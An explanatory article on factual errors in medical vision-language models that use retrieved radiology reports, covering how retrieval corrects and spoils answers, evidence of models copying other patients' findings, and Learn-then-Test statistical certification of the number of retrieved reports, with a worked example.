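# Statistical control of factual errors in medical vision-language models that use retrieval

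## Medical vision-language models, retrieval and factual errors

A medical vision-language model (also called a Med-LVLM or medical VLM) writes text in response to a medical image and a text prompt. For example, it can answer a question about a chest X-ray or draft a radiology report from it. These models make factual errors, which are fluent statements that the patient's scan does not support. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. In medical imaging, these documents are mostly reports that doctors wrote about similar images.

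Retrieval corrects some answers but makes others wrong, and it does not by itself guarantee a limit on the error rate. Some researchers run statistical tests on labelled cases to put an upper bound on that rate. Others use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked better, so that it learns when to rely on its own interpretation of the image instead of the retrieved text.

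### From an image and a question to text

A typical model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A projection layer converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Perception-Reasoning Governance*, write the calculation as

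$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \mathrm{Enc}(I), q)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $\mathrm{Enc}(I)$ the list of patch vectors, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ everything the model has written so far. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. Answering a yes/no question may take a single step, but a report takes many, and a wrong finding in its first sentence becomes part of the input for every later sentence.

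The formula does not specify how much the image affects the answer. A model can give "No" a high probability because the picture shows no nodule or because most patients in its training data had none, and the output looks the same either way. Retrieved reports are added to the model's input as extra text alongside the question.

### What counts as a factual error

The simplest case is the yes/no question. In *RULE*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested their system on questions such as "Is there any pulmonary nodule?" The language model GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from radiologists' reports and checked them in a second round, and the researchers then removed questions with obvious faults by hand. If the report records no nodule and the model answers "Yes", that is a factual error. The error rate is the fraction of answers that are wrong.

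Written reports are harder to score. Suppose a radiologist describes a normal heart and clear lungs with no fluid, and the model's draft reads: "The heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion." The draft makes two claims, meaning statements that can be checked separately. The first is correct, but the second is a factual error, since a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung and the patient has none. A draft can also omit a finding, and checking the claims it does make will not reveal the omission.

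One can also turn a report sentence into a yes/no question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) included 696 such questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. Each asks whether a sentence describes the radiograph, and in 576 of them the dataset's makers had deliberately put an error in the sentence.

Hao and colleagues adopt a classification of errors by cause into visual misinterpretation (the model misreads the image), knowledge deficiency (it lacks the medical facts) and context misalignment (the answer does not fit the information about the case). Retrieved reports may well help with missing knowledge. It is less clear that they help with misreading, because each report describes a different patient.

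### The retrieval pipeline

RULE's pipeline is typical. It starts with a retriever, a search program made of one encoder for images and one for text, which Xia and colleagues train on images paired with their own reports. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the vector for image $i$ and the vector for report $j$. In a batch of $N$ pairs, image $i$ adds to the training loss the amount

$$\ell_i = \log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}}\Big) - S_{ii}$$

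This number is small when the image is closer to its own report than to the other reports in the batch. Each report adds a corresponding term, and training minimises the average over all images and reports.

When a new patient's image arrives, the retriever computes its vector, compares it with the vectors of all the stored reports and retrieves the $k$ reports with the highest similarity. Because it compares the image with text, it looks for reports whose wording seems to fit the scan, not for earlier patients with similar scans. The system then assembles a prompt from the image, the question, the retrieved reports and an instruction to answer using both image and report. The instruction contains no rule for cases where the two disagree. The model then writes its answer token by token, as before.

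The same group soon extended the design in *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). *MMed-RAG* keeps the overall pipeline but first uses a classifier to identify the type of image (radiology, pathology or ophthalmology), then passes the image to a retriever trained for that type.

RULE, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2024, combines a method for choosing $k$, the number of retrieved reports, with fine-tuning to reduce over-reliance on those reports. Practitioners commonly take the top three or five reports, but a few reports may miss what the question needs, while many bring in irrelevant or inaccurate text. Xia and colleagues therefore measure the error rate for each candidate $k$ on labelled cases and keep only the values that pass a statistical test. They define over-reliance as answering a question wrongly with retrieved reports but correctly without them. They collect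 such cases, pair each wrong answer with the correct one, and fine-tune the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. The conference abstract gives an average improvement in accuracy of 20.8% on yes/no questions. This is a relative improvement, as mean accuracy over three datasets rose from 71.4% to 86.3%, or about 15 percentage points. A longer version of the paper gives 47.4% instead, but that average also includes scores for written reports.

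### The datasets

Three public collections recur throughout this literature. MIMIC-CXR is a large set of chest X-rays with the associated radiology reports. IU-Xray also pairs chest X-rays with diagnostic reports. Harvard-FairVLMed contains fundus images, which are photographs of the back of the eye, together with text; its makers built it to study whether models treat demographic groups differently. Xia and colleagues used only a part of each:

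| Dataset | Contents | Image–text pairs for training the retriever | Test images | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays and radiology reports | 3,000 | 700 | 3,470 |
| IU-Xray | Chest X-rays and diagnostic reports | 1,035 | 589 | 2,573 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | Fundus images and clinical text | 7,000 | 713 | 4,285 |

Each test image thus yields four to six questions on average. The stored reports come from the training portion of the same dataset as the test images, an advantage that a hospital using another institution's archive would not have. The datasets also differ in ways that affect results. Xia and colleagues attribute their smaller gains on MIMIC-CXR to the length of its reports, which they think confuses the model.

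### Risk, calibration and the terms of a guarantee

A hospital wants to know a system's *risk*, the expected rate of factual errors on future cases. The error rate on a test set measures only past cases and can differ from the risk by chance alone. For example, a system with a true risk of 15% will make 12 or fewer mistakes in a sample of 100 questions about one time in four, and anyone who saw only that sample might think the system is better than it is.

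Statistical control of the risk begins with a *calibration set*: labelled cases that play no part in training and serve only to set or certify a parameter, such as the number of retrieved reports. The user then chooses two numbers. The *risk tolerance* α is the highest error rate the user will accept, say 15%. The *failure probability* δ is the allowed chance that the certified bound is wrong, say 5%. In symbols, the procedure aims for

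$$P(\text{risk} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The 95% probability refers to the draw of the calibration set, not to the share of patients who get a correct answer. If a thousand hospitals with similar patients each drew a calibration set and ran the procedure, we would expect at most about 50 to certify a setting whose true error rate exceeds 15%. For the rest, the bound would hold only as an average over cases, so errors could still cluster in one disease or one group of patients.

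The calibration cases must also resemble the future ones. The usual condition is that calibration and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. X-rays drawn at random from a single archive meet this condition, but calibration cases from an old scanner followed by future cases from a new one do not, because the early cases differ recognizably from the late ones. Xia and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same source and none carries information about another.

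### Where the models stand in late 2026

Medical models have changed a great deal since RULE. The broadest recent comparison is in *Sage-Med* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, November 2026), which introduced a medical model called Sage-Med-Preview and compared it with 77 others. Sage-Med-Preview has 35 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), of which 3 billion are active at a time. The strongest general-purpose model with a full set of results was OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol. The table gives scores in percent.

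| Test | GPT-6.2-Sol (general) | Sage-Med-Preview (medical) | Best other medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad questions about medical images (five benchmarks) | 76.81 | 80.05 | 78.37 |
| College-level questions on medical figures (two benchmarks) | 86.18 | 69.54 | 57.16 |
| Marking the right region with a box (MedSG-Bench) | 64.25 | 30.74 | 5.65 |
| Private data from hospitals (11 scores) | 51.24 | 57.72 | at most 42.97 |

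Medical training does not guarantee an advantage over general models. Hu and colleagues compared 22 earlier medical models with 29 general ones, and the medical group had the lower average on 43 of 45 public benchmarks. Sage-Med-Preview narrows the gap and in places reverses it. On 15 specialised image benchmarks it averages 59.81%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5.5 at 52.95%. The list of models it beats on that average omits GPT-6.2-Sol, GPT-6.2-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon, which suggests that they scored higher, though the last two were tested on only some of the benchmarks. Report writing remains far from solved. On MIMIC-CXR, Sage-Med-Preview scores 54.63% on RaTEScore, which measures how well the key medical entities in the draft match those in the radiologist's report.

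Models still handle text much better than images, which matters for retrieval because it gives them more text. Across 68 models, Hu and colleagues found an average score of 68.93% on text-only benchmarks and 44.59% on those with images. Letting a model reason at length before answering hardly changed its results on perception. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it tests both kinds of input from the same dataset. Google's Gemma 4 31B reached an AUROC of 0.942 from the text of CT reports but only 0.732 from the CT volumes. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Given a scan and retrieved reports, such a model handles the reports better than the scan, even though the reports describe other patients.

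Radiologists still answer chest X-ray questions more accurately than open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lotfinia and colleagues gave eight of these models and two radiologists a balanced set of 200 questions. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%. On the full set of 2,548 questions, a language model that never received the images scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that received the images. The study did not include the leading proprietary models, so it does not show how they compare with radiologists.

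The main experiments in RULE and MMed-RAG used LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model with 7 billion parameters. On yes/no questions from IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, Hao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 71.9% for LLaVA-Med-1.5 and 85.1% for InternVL3.5-8B, a general model of about the same size, both without retrieval or extra tuning. A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Med did even worse in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, where it answered "Yes" to every question whatever the image. The accuracies in RULE and MMed-RAG are therefore out of date as measures of what medical models can do. The statistical test is still useful, since it needs only a model's answers on labelled cases and works the same way for strong and weak models. The gains from preference tuning may be smaller for a model that makes fewer mistakes or different ones.

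## How retrieved reports correct answers and how they spoil them

A report retrieved from another patient can correct the model's misreading of an image if both patients have the same findings, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one if their findings differ. Both outcomes are common. How often each occurs depends on which reports the retriever selects, how many go into the prompt, and how much the image affects the answer.

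### How the retriever ranks reports

RULE's retriever follows the design of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions. Xia and colleagues encode the images with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and the reports with BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical text. Both encoders produce vectors of the same length. The similarity between image $i$, with vector $v_i$, and report $j$, with vector $t_j$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

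$$S_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot t_j}{|v_i|\,|t_j|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The two encoders come from different sources, so at first their vectors have nothing to do with each other. Contrastive training brings them into line. Each step takes a batch of 32 images with their 32 reports and computes all 1,024 similarities. The training loss given earlier equals $-\log p_i$, where

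$$p_i = \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}}}$$

can be read as the probability of picking image $i$'s own report out of the batch. Raising $p_i$ pushes image $i$ away from the other 31 reports, even those that describe the same findings. Two patients with normal chest X-rays may have almost identical reports, yet the loss still pushes each image away from the other patient's report.

The printed formula also lacks a scaling factor that CLIP applies to the similarities. Without it, an image would have a $p_i$ of only 8% even if its own report scored 1 and the others scored 0. Xia and colleagues write that they follow CLIP's settings, so they may have used the factor but left it out of the formula.

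In MMed-RAG, Xia and colleagues tested how well their radiology retriever finds an image's own report. The retriever ranked that report first for 45.6% of images and in the top five for 71.8%, compared with 15.7% and 23.8% for BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical encoder. But a new patient has no report yet, so the retriever must return reports about other people. The test does not measure how often those people share the new patient's findings.

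RULE's search also uses only the image, so questions about a nodule and about heart size retrieve the same $k$ reports if they concern the same scan. *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations* (Jimenez-Pano, Escalante and Hernández-Farías, 2026) compared searches by image, by question and by a learned combination of the two. It used the three datasets from RULE and left the answering model, LLaVA-Med-1.5, unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent; the combined search is the basic version with BiomedCLIP encoders.

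| Search by | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR | Harvard-FairVLMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.47 | 75.79 | 63.03 |
| Image only | 86.83 | 73.25 | 49.86 |
| Question only | 78.45 | 81.90 | 70.46 |
| Image and question | 76.06 | 82.61 | 90.72 |

No method was best on every dataset, and image-only search lowered accuracy on two of the three. Searching with only the question retrieves reports that have no connection to the patient's scan, yet it raised accuracy on all three datasets. Some of the benefit of retrieval may therefore come from something other than information about similar patients, such as a change in how readily the model answers "Yes". The no-retrieval scores are identical to those in RULE, which suggests that Jimenez-Pano and colleagues copied them. If so, differences in set-up could account for part of the gains.

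### Similar scans with different findings

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Embedding Bottleneck*, measured how much the abnormalities in similar chest CT scans overlap. For each patient, they took the ten nearest matches and, for each match, divided the number of abnormalities both patients had by the number that at least one of them had. For the lungs, with 11 possible abnormalities, the average overlap was 0.351 when they compared images with images and 0.313 when they compared images with report text, as RULE does. Choosing matches by the true labels would have given 0.992, so the archive contained good matches. Searching with the text of the patient's own report reached 0.563, but a new patient does not have a report.

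Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the image vectors. In CT-CLIP, an encoder for CT scans, two of 512 independent directions account for 90% of the variation between scans, compared with 243 directions in CLIP for ordinary photographs. Chest scans look broadly alike, and a small nodule changes very little of the image, so two scans that show different diseases can have nearly the same vector.

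Chest X-rays show a similar pattern. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) used BiomedCLIP to retrieve three reports for each of 100 MIMIC-CXR studies from an archive of 400 studies of other patients. 55 of the 72 studies with an abnormality received at least one report that shared a finding, and 24 of the 28 without one received at least one abnormal report. Idoko and colleagues conclude that anatomy and the way the image was taken affect the image vectors more than disease does. The make-up of the archive probably matters too. If 72% of its studies were also abnormal, three reports drawn at random would include an abnormal one about 98% of the time, so the retriever did somewhat better than chance.

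Selecting reports by predicted disease works better than selecting them by appearance, at least for CT. In *MonteRET*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a system that drafts a chest CT report and then has a language model revise it using retrieved reports. They scored the drafts by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) with recall (the share of true findings that the draft includes). On 100 scans, F1 was 0.255 without retrieval, 0.247 with reports from similar-looking scans, and 0.544 with reports from patients with the conditions that a separate classifier predicted.

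The gain did not carry over to another hospital. On 82 scans from a New York medical centre, the full system had a recall of 0.087, compared with 0.088 for the version without retrieval. Lin and colleagues point to differences in reporting style and to the lack of local reports in the archive.

### Too few reports and too many

Idoko and colleagues measured the trade-off in choosing $k$. With only the top report, the retrieved text on average covered 33% of the patient's true findings and contained 0.99 findings that the patient did not have. With three reports, these averages rose to 60% and 2.18. If each report covered findings independently of the others, three would have covered about 70%. Coverage probably fell short of that because similar reports repeat one another and some findings are rare in the archive.

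The later reports are also weaker matches. In an example from MMed-RAG, similarity fell sharply after about the ninth report. Still, one report is often too few. When Jimenez-Pano and colleagues reduced $k$ from five to one in their combined search, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 62.39% on IU-Xray, but by only about two points on the other datasets.

Retrieving more reports does not always add false findings. Lin and colleagues instructed their language model to include a condition only if most of the retrieved reports mentioned it. Precision then rose from 0.434 with one report to 0.441 with three and 0.530 with ten, because a stray finding in a single report was no longer enough to put it in the draft. Recall fell from 0.877 to 0.822 and then 0.659, which is still far above the 0.173 without retrieval. The effect of $k$ thus depends on how the reports are selected and how the model is instructed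 to use them.

Idoko and colleagues also simulated a filter that keeps a report only if its findings overlap enough with the patient's. It removed 61% of the unsupported findings and left coverage at 60%, so the helpful text can be at least partly separated from the harmful text. But the filter used the patient's true labels, which are not available when the scan arrives. When they replaced those labels with the findings in the model's draft, coverage fell to 16% because the draft missed so many findings. They suggest using a dedicated X-ray classifier instead, but did not test one.

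A model's answer sometimes depends on which report it gets. In *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, Mazor and Hope (2025) gave two general-purpose models one retrieved case at a time. The answer changed from case to case for between 3% and 93% of patients, depending on the dataset and the model. The highest figure comes from a set of eye photographs with 14 possible labels, which leave more room for answers to differ. Patients whose answers changed were harder to diagnose even without retrieval, so disagreement between answers could serve as a warning sign.

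In many of these instances, at least one of the retrieved cases led to the right answer. This is less encouraging for yes/no questions, because whenever two answers disagree, one of them must be right. It is hard to tell which answer is right. When Mazor and Hope asked OpenAI's o3 model to pick the most informative case, it generally did worse than combining the answers.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

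In RULE, Xia and colleagues measured over-reliance before any preference tuning as the share of wrong answers given with retrieved reports that had been right without them. This share was 47.42% on IU-Xray, 47.44% on Harvard-FairVLMed and 58.69% on MIMIC-CXR. These percentages leave out the answers that retrieval corrected, but the numbers of corrected and spoiled answers can both be calculated by combining the percentages with accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper.

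Let $A_0$ be the accuracy without retrieval, $A_1$ the accuracy with it, and $r$ the over-reliance share. As fractions of all answers,

$$\text{spoiled} = r\,(1 - A_1), \qquad \text{corrected} = A_1 - A_0 + \text{spoiled}$$

On MIMIC-CXR, 32.65% of answers were wrong with retrieval, and 58.69% of those had been right before, so retrieval spoiled about 19% of all answers. Accuracy fell by only 8.4 points, so retrieval must have corrected about 11%. The other datasets work the same way:

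| Percent of all answers | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 75.47 | 63.03 | 75.79 |
| Right with retrieval | 77.15 | 66.21 | 67.35 |
| Spoiled by retrieval | 10.8 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Corrected by retrieval | 12.5 | 19.2 | 10.7 |

A gain of under two points on IU-Xray therefore conceals a change in almost a quarter of the answers.

The calculation assumes that the over-reliance figures and the accuracies come from the same test questions and the same $k$, but Xia and colleagues do not state $k$ for plain retrieval. When they collected examples for tuning, they found spoiled answers to 1,579 of 6,761 questions on IU-Xray (23%), 2,259 of 6,271 on Harvard-FairVLMed (36%) and 1,106 of 4,951 on MIMIC-CXR (22%). The first two shares are more than twice the estimates in the table. These questions were different and $k$ may have been too, but the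 extent of the harm is uncertain by about a factor of two.

The estimates also show why the same reports can help one model and harm another. On these figures, retrieval corrected between 44% and 52% of the answers that had been wrong, and spoiled between 14% and 25% of those that had been right. The reports clearly contain useful information. But an accurate model has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. If $f$ is the fraction of wrong answers that retrieval corrects and $s$ the fraction of right answers that it spoils, retrieval raises accuracy only when

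$$A_0 < \frac{f}{f+s}$$

This threshold is about 78% for IU-Xray, 67% for Harvard-FairVLMed and 64% for MIMIC-CXR. LLaVA-Med-1.5 was already 76% accurate on MIMIC-CXR, which is why it lost accuracy there. A stronger model would lose more accuracy if $f$ and $s$ stayed the same, though it would probably also keep more of its correct answers.

In MMed-RAG, Xia and colleagues repeated the over-reliance measurement on Harvard-FairVLMed and obtained 43.31%, but they defined this figure in two ways. In the method description, it is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. In the later analysis and the appendix, it is the share of wrong answers that had originally been correct. Given RULE's accuracies for this dataset, retrieval would have turned about 27% of all answers from correct to wrong under the first definition, and about 15% under the second. The second definition is probably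 the intended one, because the appendix states it explicitly and 43.31% is close to RULE's 47.44%.

The reported figures for other models are 46.06% for miniGPT-Med, 33.74% for Med-Flamingo and 24.80% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If these are shares of errors, they do not show which models are most easily misled by reports. A model that makes many mistakes without retrieved reports will have a low share because those mistakes add to its total errors.

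### Copying from the reports

A second test in MMed-RAG examined whether the reports can replace the image. Xia and colleagues swapped the patient's image for an unrelated one covered in heavy noise and kept the questions that LLaVA-Med-1.5 then answered wrongly. When they added reports retrieved for the original image, the model answered 55.08% of these questions correctly, still without the patient's image. They interpret this as the model copying from the reports.

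Adding the reports changed the answer in 55% of cases. Because the questions are yes/no, any change to a wrong answer makes it right, and a coin toss would also have corrected half of them. Showing that the content of the reports was responsible would also require a comparison with reports about unrelated patients. The contrast between models is more informative, since the answer changed in only 12.54% of cases with GPT-4o.

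Idoko and colleagues made that kind of comparison for written reports. They had LLaVA-1.5, a general model with 7 billion parameters, draft three reports for each of their 100 studies, one with the image alone, one with the three retrieved reports added, and one with three reports chosen to have the wrong findings added instead. A program called CheXbert then marked which of 14 conditions each draft, each retrieved report and each radiologist's report described as present. They counted a retrieval-induced hallucination whenever a condition appeared in the draft and in a retrieved report but not in the radiologist's report.

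| | Image alone | Retrieved reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for the 14 conditions | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Drafts with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Drafts with eight or more words copied from a retrieved report | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Ordinary retrieval doubled the F1 score and, in 55 of the 100 studies, recovered a true finding that the image-only draft had missed. It also put another patient's findings into three quarters of the drafts. Some overlap between the drafts and the retrieved reports would occur by chance, so Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only drafts with the reports that the model would have received. Only 18% of the image-only drafts contained an unsupported finding that also appeared in those reports.

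The copied text often included details specific to another patient, such as a catheter, thyroid goitre or missing breast. The longest copied passage in a draft was typically 17 words, and the longest in any draft was 70. A reader might notice when a draft wrongly reports a missing breast, but a copied sentence about a small effusion would look like any other finding.

A closer match did not make retrieval less likely to introduce a false finding. The top match had an average similarity of 0.944 in the studies where retrieval introduced a false finding and 0.941 in the others. When Idoko and colleagues divided the studies into four groups by similarity, the group with the closest matches had the highest rate of harm, at 84%. Discarding reports below a similarity threshold would not have prevented these errors.

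The study is small, and LLaVA-1.5 is an old general-purpose model that missed most findings in all three conditions. A medical model might copy less, and a larger archive might supply better matches. The experiment is better evidence of how copying happens than of how often a current system would do it.

### How much the image affects the answer

A model that gets little information from the image has little basis for rejecting a misleading report. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model relies on the image by changing the image and keeping the question the same. The test used 400 questions from four medical benchmarks and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model. Accuracy was 56.5% with the right image, 43.5% with a plain grey one, 43.8% with the right image cut into small squares and shuffled, and 34.5% with no image. The right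 image thus improved accuracy by only 13 percentage points over the grey one. Shuffling left the answer unchanged for 51.8% of the questions.

Further training on medical images did not necessarily make the model use them more. A version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning on medical image questions scored 58.8% with the right image and 54.8% with no image. Nearly all of the improvement was in answering without the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar and Murali, 2026), an earlier study, found that a model trained only on medical text kept 81% of its performance on one radiology benchmark when every image was blank.

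Zafar and colleagues also replaced images with close look-alikes that had a different correct answer. A model that uses the image should then give an answer that is wrong for the original image. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on benchmarks of everyday pictures. Part of this large gap may arise because medical look-alikes are harder to tell apart.

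Neither study gave the models retrieved reports, so the connection with over-reliance is an inference. But it fits the noisy-image test in MMed-RAG, where GPT-4o, the model whose answers changed least when reports were added, also had the lowest over-reliance figure.

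## Choosing the number of retrieved reports with a statistical test

A hospital has to find the best number of retrieved reports, $k$, by measurement. It can run the model on labelled cases with several values of $k$ and keep the one with the lowest error rate. This often finds a reasonable $k$, but the error rate measured for it is too low on average. Suppose five values of $k$ all have a true error rate of 20%. With 500 questions, chance alone typically moves each observed rate by a point or two, and if the five rates varied independently, the lowest would average about 18%. In practice the bias is smaller, because the rates come from the same questions and tend to rise and fall together.

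RULE uses a procedure that accounts for this bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Learn then Test* as a way to certify the settings of any trained model without retraining it. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, compared it with ordinary tuning, which chooses the setting with the lowest observed error, on image classification and wireless network scheduling. Ordinary tuning broke the risk limit much more often than the user had allowed, while Learn-then-Test stayed within the allowed rate.

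### The steps of Learn-then-Test

Applied to the number of retrieved reports, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the risk tolerance α, the failure probability δ and a list of candidate values, say $k$ = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20, before looking at the calibration set.
2. Run the model on all $n$ calibration questions with each candidate and record the observed error rate $\hat R_k$.
3. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its true risk $R(k)$ exceeds α, and compute a p-value for that hypothesis.
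4. Accept the candidates whose p-values are small enough, after a correction for the number of candidates.

The null hypothesis is that a candidate is unsafe, and the calibration data must provide the evidence against it. A p-value measures that evidence. If the risk exceeds α, the p-value falls below any given number $u$ with probability at most $u$. Suppose a hospital tests a single candidate and accepts it when $p \le 0.10$. If the candidate were unsafe, the hospital would accept it at most 10% of the time.

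RULE and *Learn then Test* both use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which takes the smaller of two bounds:

$$p_k = \min\Big(e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R_k,\,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\hat R_k \rceil\big)\Big)$$

$$h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

In the second bound, $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of mistakes in $n$ independent answers from a model whose true error rate is exactly α, and $n\hat R_k$ is the number of mistakes the real model made. The probability is the chance that a model with error rate α would do at least this well by luck. The constant $e$, about 2.72, makes the bound valid for fractional errors, such as the share of wrong statements in a report. In the first bound, $h$ measures how far the observed rate lies below α. It is zero when the observed rate is at or above α, which makes the bound 1.

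A yes/no answer is either right or wrong, so the factor $e$ is unnecessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop it in their example with right-or-wrong predictions and use the binomial probability alone. Xia and colleagues keep it, although RULE's questions are all yes/no. Keeping it leaves the guarantee valid but makes the test harder to pass. The table compares four valid p-values for $n$ = 500 and α = 0.20. The first is a simpler formula, $e^{-2n(\alpha - \hat R_k)^2}$, which Farzaneh and Simeone use to introduce the subject.

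| P-value | 15% observed error | 16% observed error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding formula | 0.082 | 0.20 |
| First bound above | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus (used in RULE) | 0.0065 | 0.036 |
| Exact binomial | 0.0024 | 0.013 |

So the same 75 mistakes in 500 answers can give a p-value of 0.082 or 0.0024, depending on the formula. A hospital should choose the formula in advance, and for yes/no questions the exact binomial is the best of the four.

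### Correcting for several candidates

Each additional candidate is another chance to accept an unsafe value by luck. The family-wise error rate is the probability of accepting at least one unsafe candidate, and Learn-then-Test works with any method that keeps this rate at or below δ.

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction. With $N$ candidates, it accepts those with $p_k \le \delta/N$. Each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most $\delta/N$, and there are at most $N$ of them, so the chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most $\delta$. This argument only adds probabilities, so it holds even though all the candidates are evaluated on the same questions.

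Fixed-sequence testing instead takes the candidates in an order that the hospital chooses in advance. It tests each one at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. It can accept an unsafe candidate only if it accepts the earliest unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ, so δ does not need to be divided by $N$.

Let $\hat\Lambda$ be the set of accepted values. The main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues is then

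$$P\Big(\max_{k \in \hat\Lambda} R(k) \le \alpha\Big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The proof takes one step. By construction, the probability that the procedure accepts at least one unsafe candidate, meaning a value with risk above α, is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains no unsafe value, so the hospital may pick any member and may reuse the calibration data to choose. It could take the accepted value with the lowest observed error, or the smallest accepted $k$, which gives the shortest prompt. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) uses the same argument to choose the fastest accepted setting of a text generator.

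The failure probability δ limits how often the procedure accepts an unsafe value of $k$. The share of accepted values that are unsafe can be much higher. Suppose many hospitals have models whose risk exceeds α at every $k$. At most a share δ of them will accept a value, but every value they accept will be unsafe. The others will get an empty set, which the theorem counts as a success.

### A worked example

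Suppose a hospital sets α = 0.20 and δ = 0.10 and tests five candidate values of $k$ on 500 yes/no questions. As $k$ increases, the observed error falls and then rises. The hospital computes Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values, as in RULE.

| $k$ | Wrong answers | Observed error | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 0.02) | Fixed sequence 5, 3, 10, 1, 20 (limit 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 22% | 1 | Fails | Not reached |
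| 3 | 80 | 16% | 0.036 | Fails | Accepted second |
| 5 | 75 | 15% | 0.0065 | Accepted | Accepted first |
| 10 | 90 | 18% | 0.39 | Fails | Fails, testing stops |
| 20 | 105 | 21% | 1 | Fails | Not reached |

With Bonferroni, the hospital can certify only $k$ = 5, because the model made five more mistakes in 500 answers with $k$ = 3. With the fixed sequence, it can certify both. Bonferroni would also accept both if the hospital used exact binomial p-values, since the p-value for $k$ = 3 would be 0.013, below the threshold of 0.02. An observed error rate of 18% fails by either method, because a model with a true error rate of 20% would do at least that well about one time in seven.

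The same test also gives an upper bound on each candidate's risk, which is more informative than a pass or failure. The bound is the lowest tolerance at which the candidate would have passed. With δ shared equally among the five candidates, the bound is about 19.3% for $k$ = 5 and 20.4% for $k$ = 3. All five bounds hold simultaneously with 90% probability.

### Why the order has to come first

The fixed sequence in the example works because it starts at $k$ = 5. The error rate is lowest at intermediate values of $k$, so testing from the smallest value up would stop at $k$ = 1 and accept nothing, and testing from the largest down would stop at $k$ = 20.

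Starting with the candidate that has the lowest observed error breaks the guarantee, because the first test would then always use the smallest of the five p-values without correcting for that selection. If all five candidates were slightly unsafe and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one had $p \le 0.10$ could reach $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. The proof for fixed sequences also fails, because it relies on the first unsafe candidate in the sequence being the same whatever the calibration data are.

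The error rate need not rise or fall steadily along the order. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* notes that any order independent of the calibration data keeps the guarantee, and a bad order only makes the procedure stop early. Some settings in that study were both slower and riskier than the reference, so it favored Holm's method, which needs no order. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with $\delta/N$, the next with $\delta/(N-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first failure. It accepts everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. In the example, it still narrowly excludes $k$ = 3, whose p-value of 0.036 exceeds 0.10/4 = 0.025.

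Angelopoulos and colleagues offer three other remedies:

- **Separate data.** The hospital can use one part of its labelled cases to find a promising order and the rest for the test. This makes a good order likely but leaves fewer cases for the p-values.
- **Several starting points.** It can begin fixed sequences at more than one place and divide δ among them. With the natural order and starting points at 3 and 10, each test has a limit of 0.05. The first sequence accepts $k$ = 3 and $k$ = 5 before it stops.
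- **A graph.** It can put all of δ on one candidate and decide in advance where that allowance goes if the candidate passes. For example, $k$ = 5 could start with 0.10 and pass 0.05 to each of its neighbours. Then $k$ = 3 passes at 0.05, and a failure at $k$ = 10 would not have prevented this.

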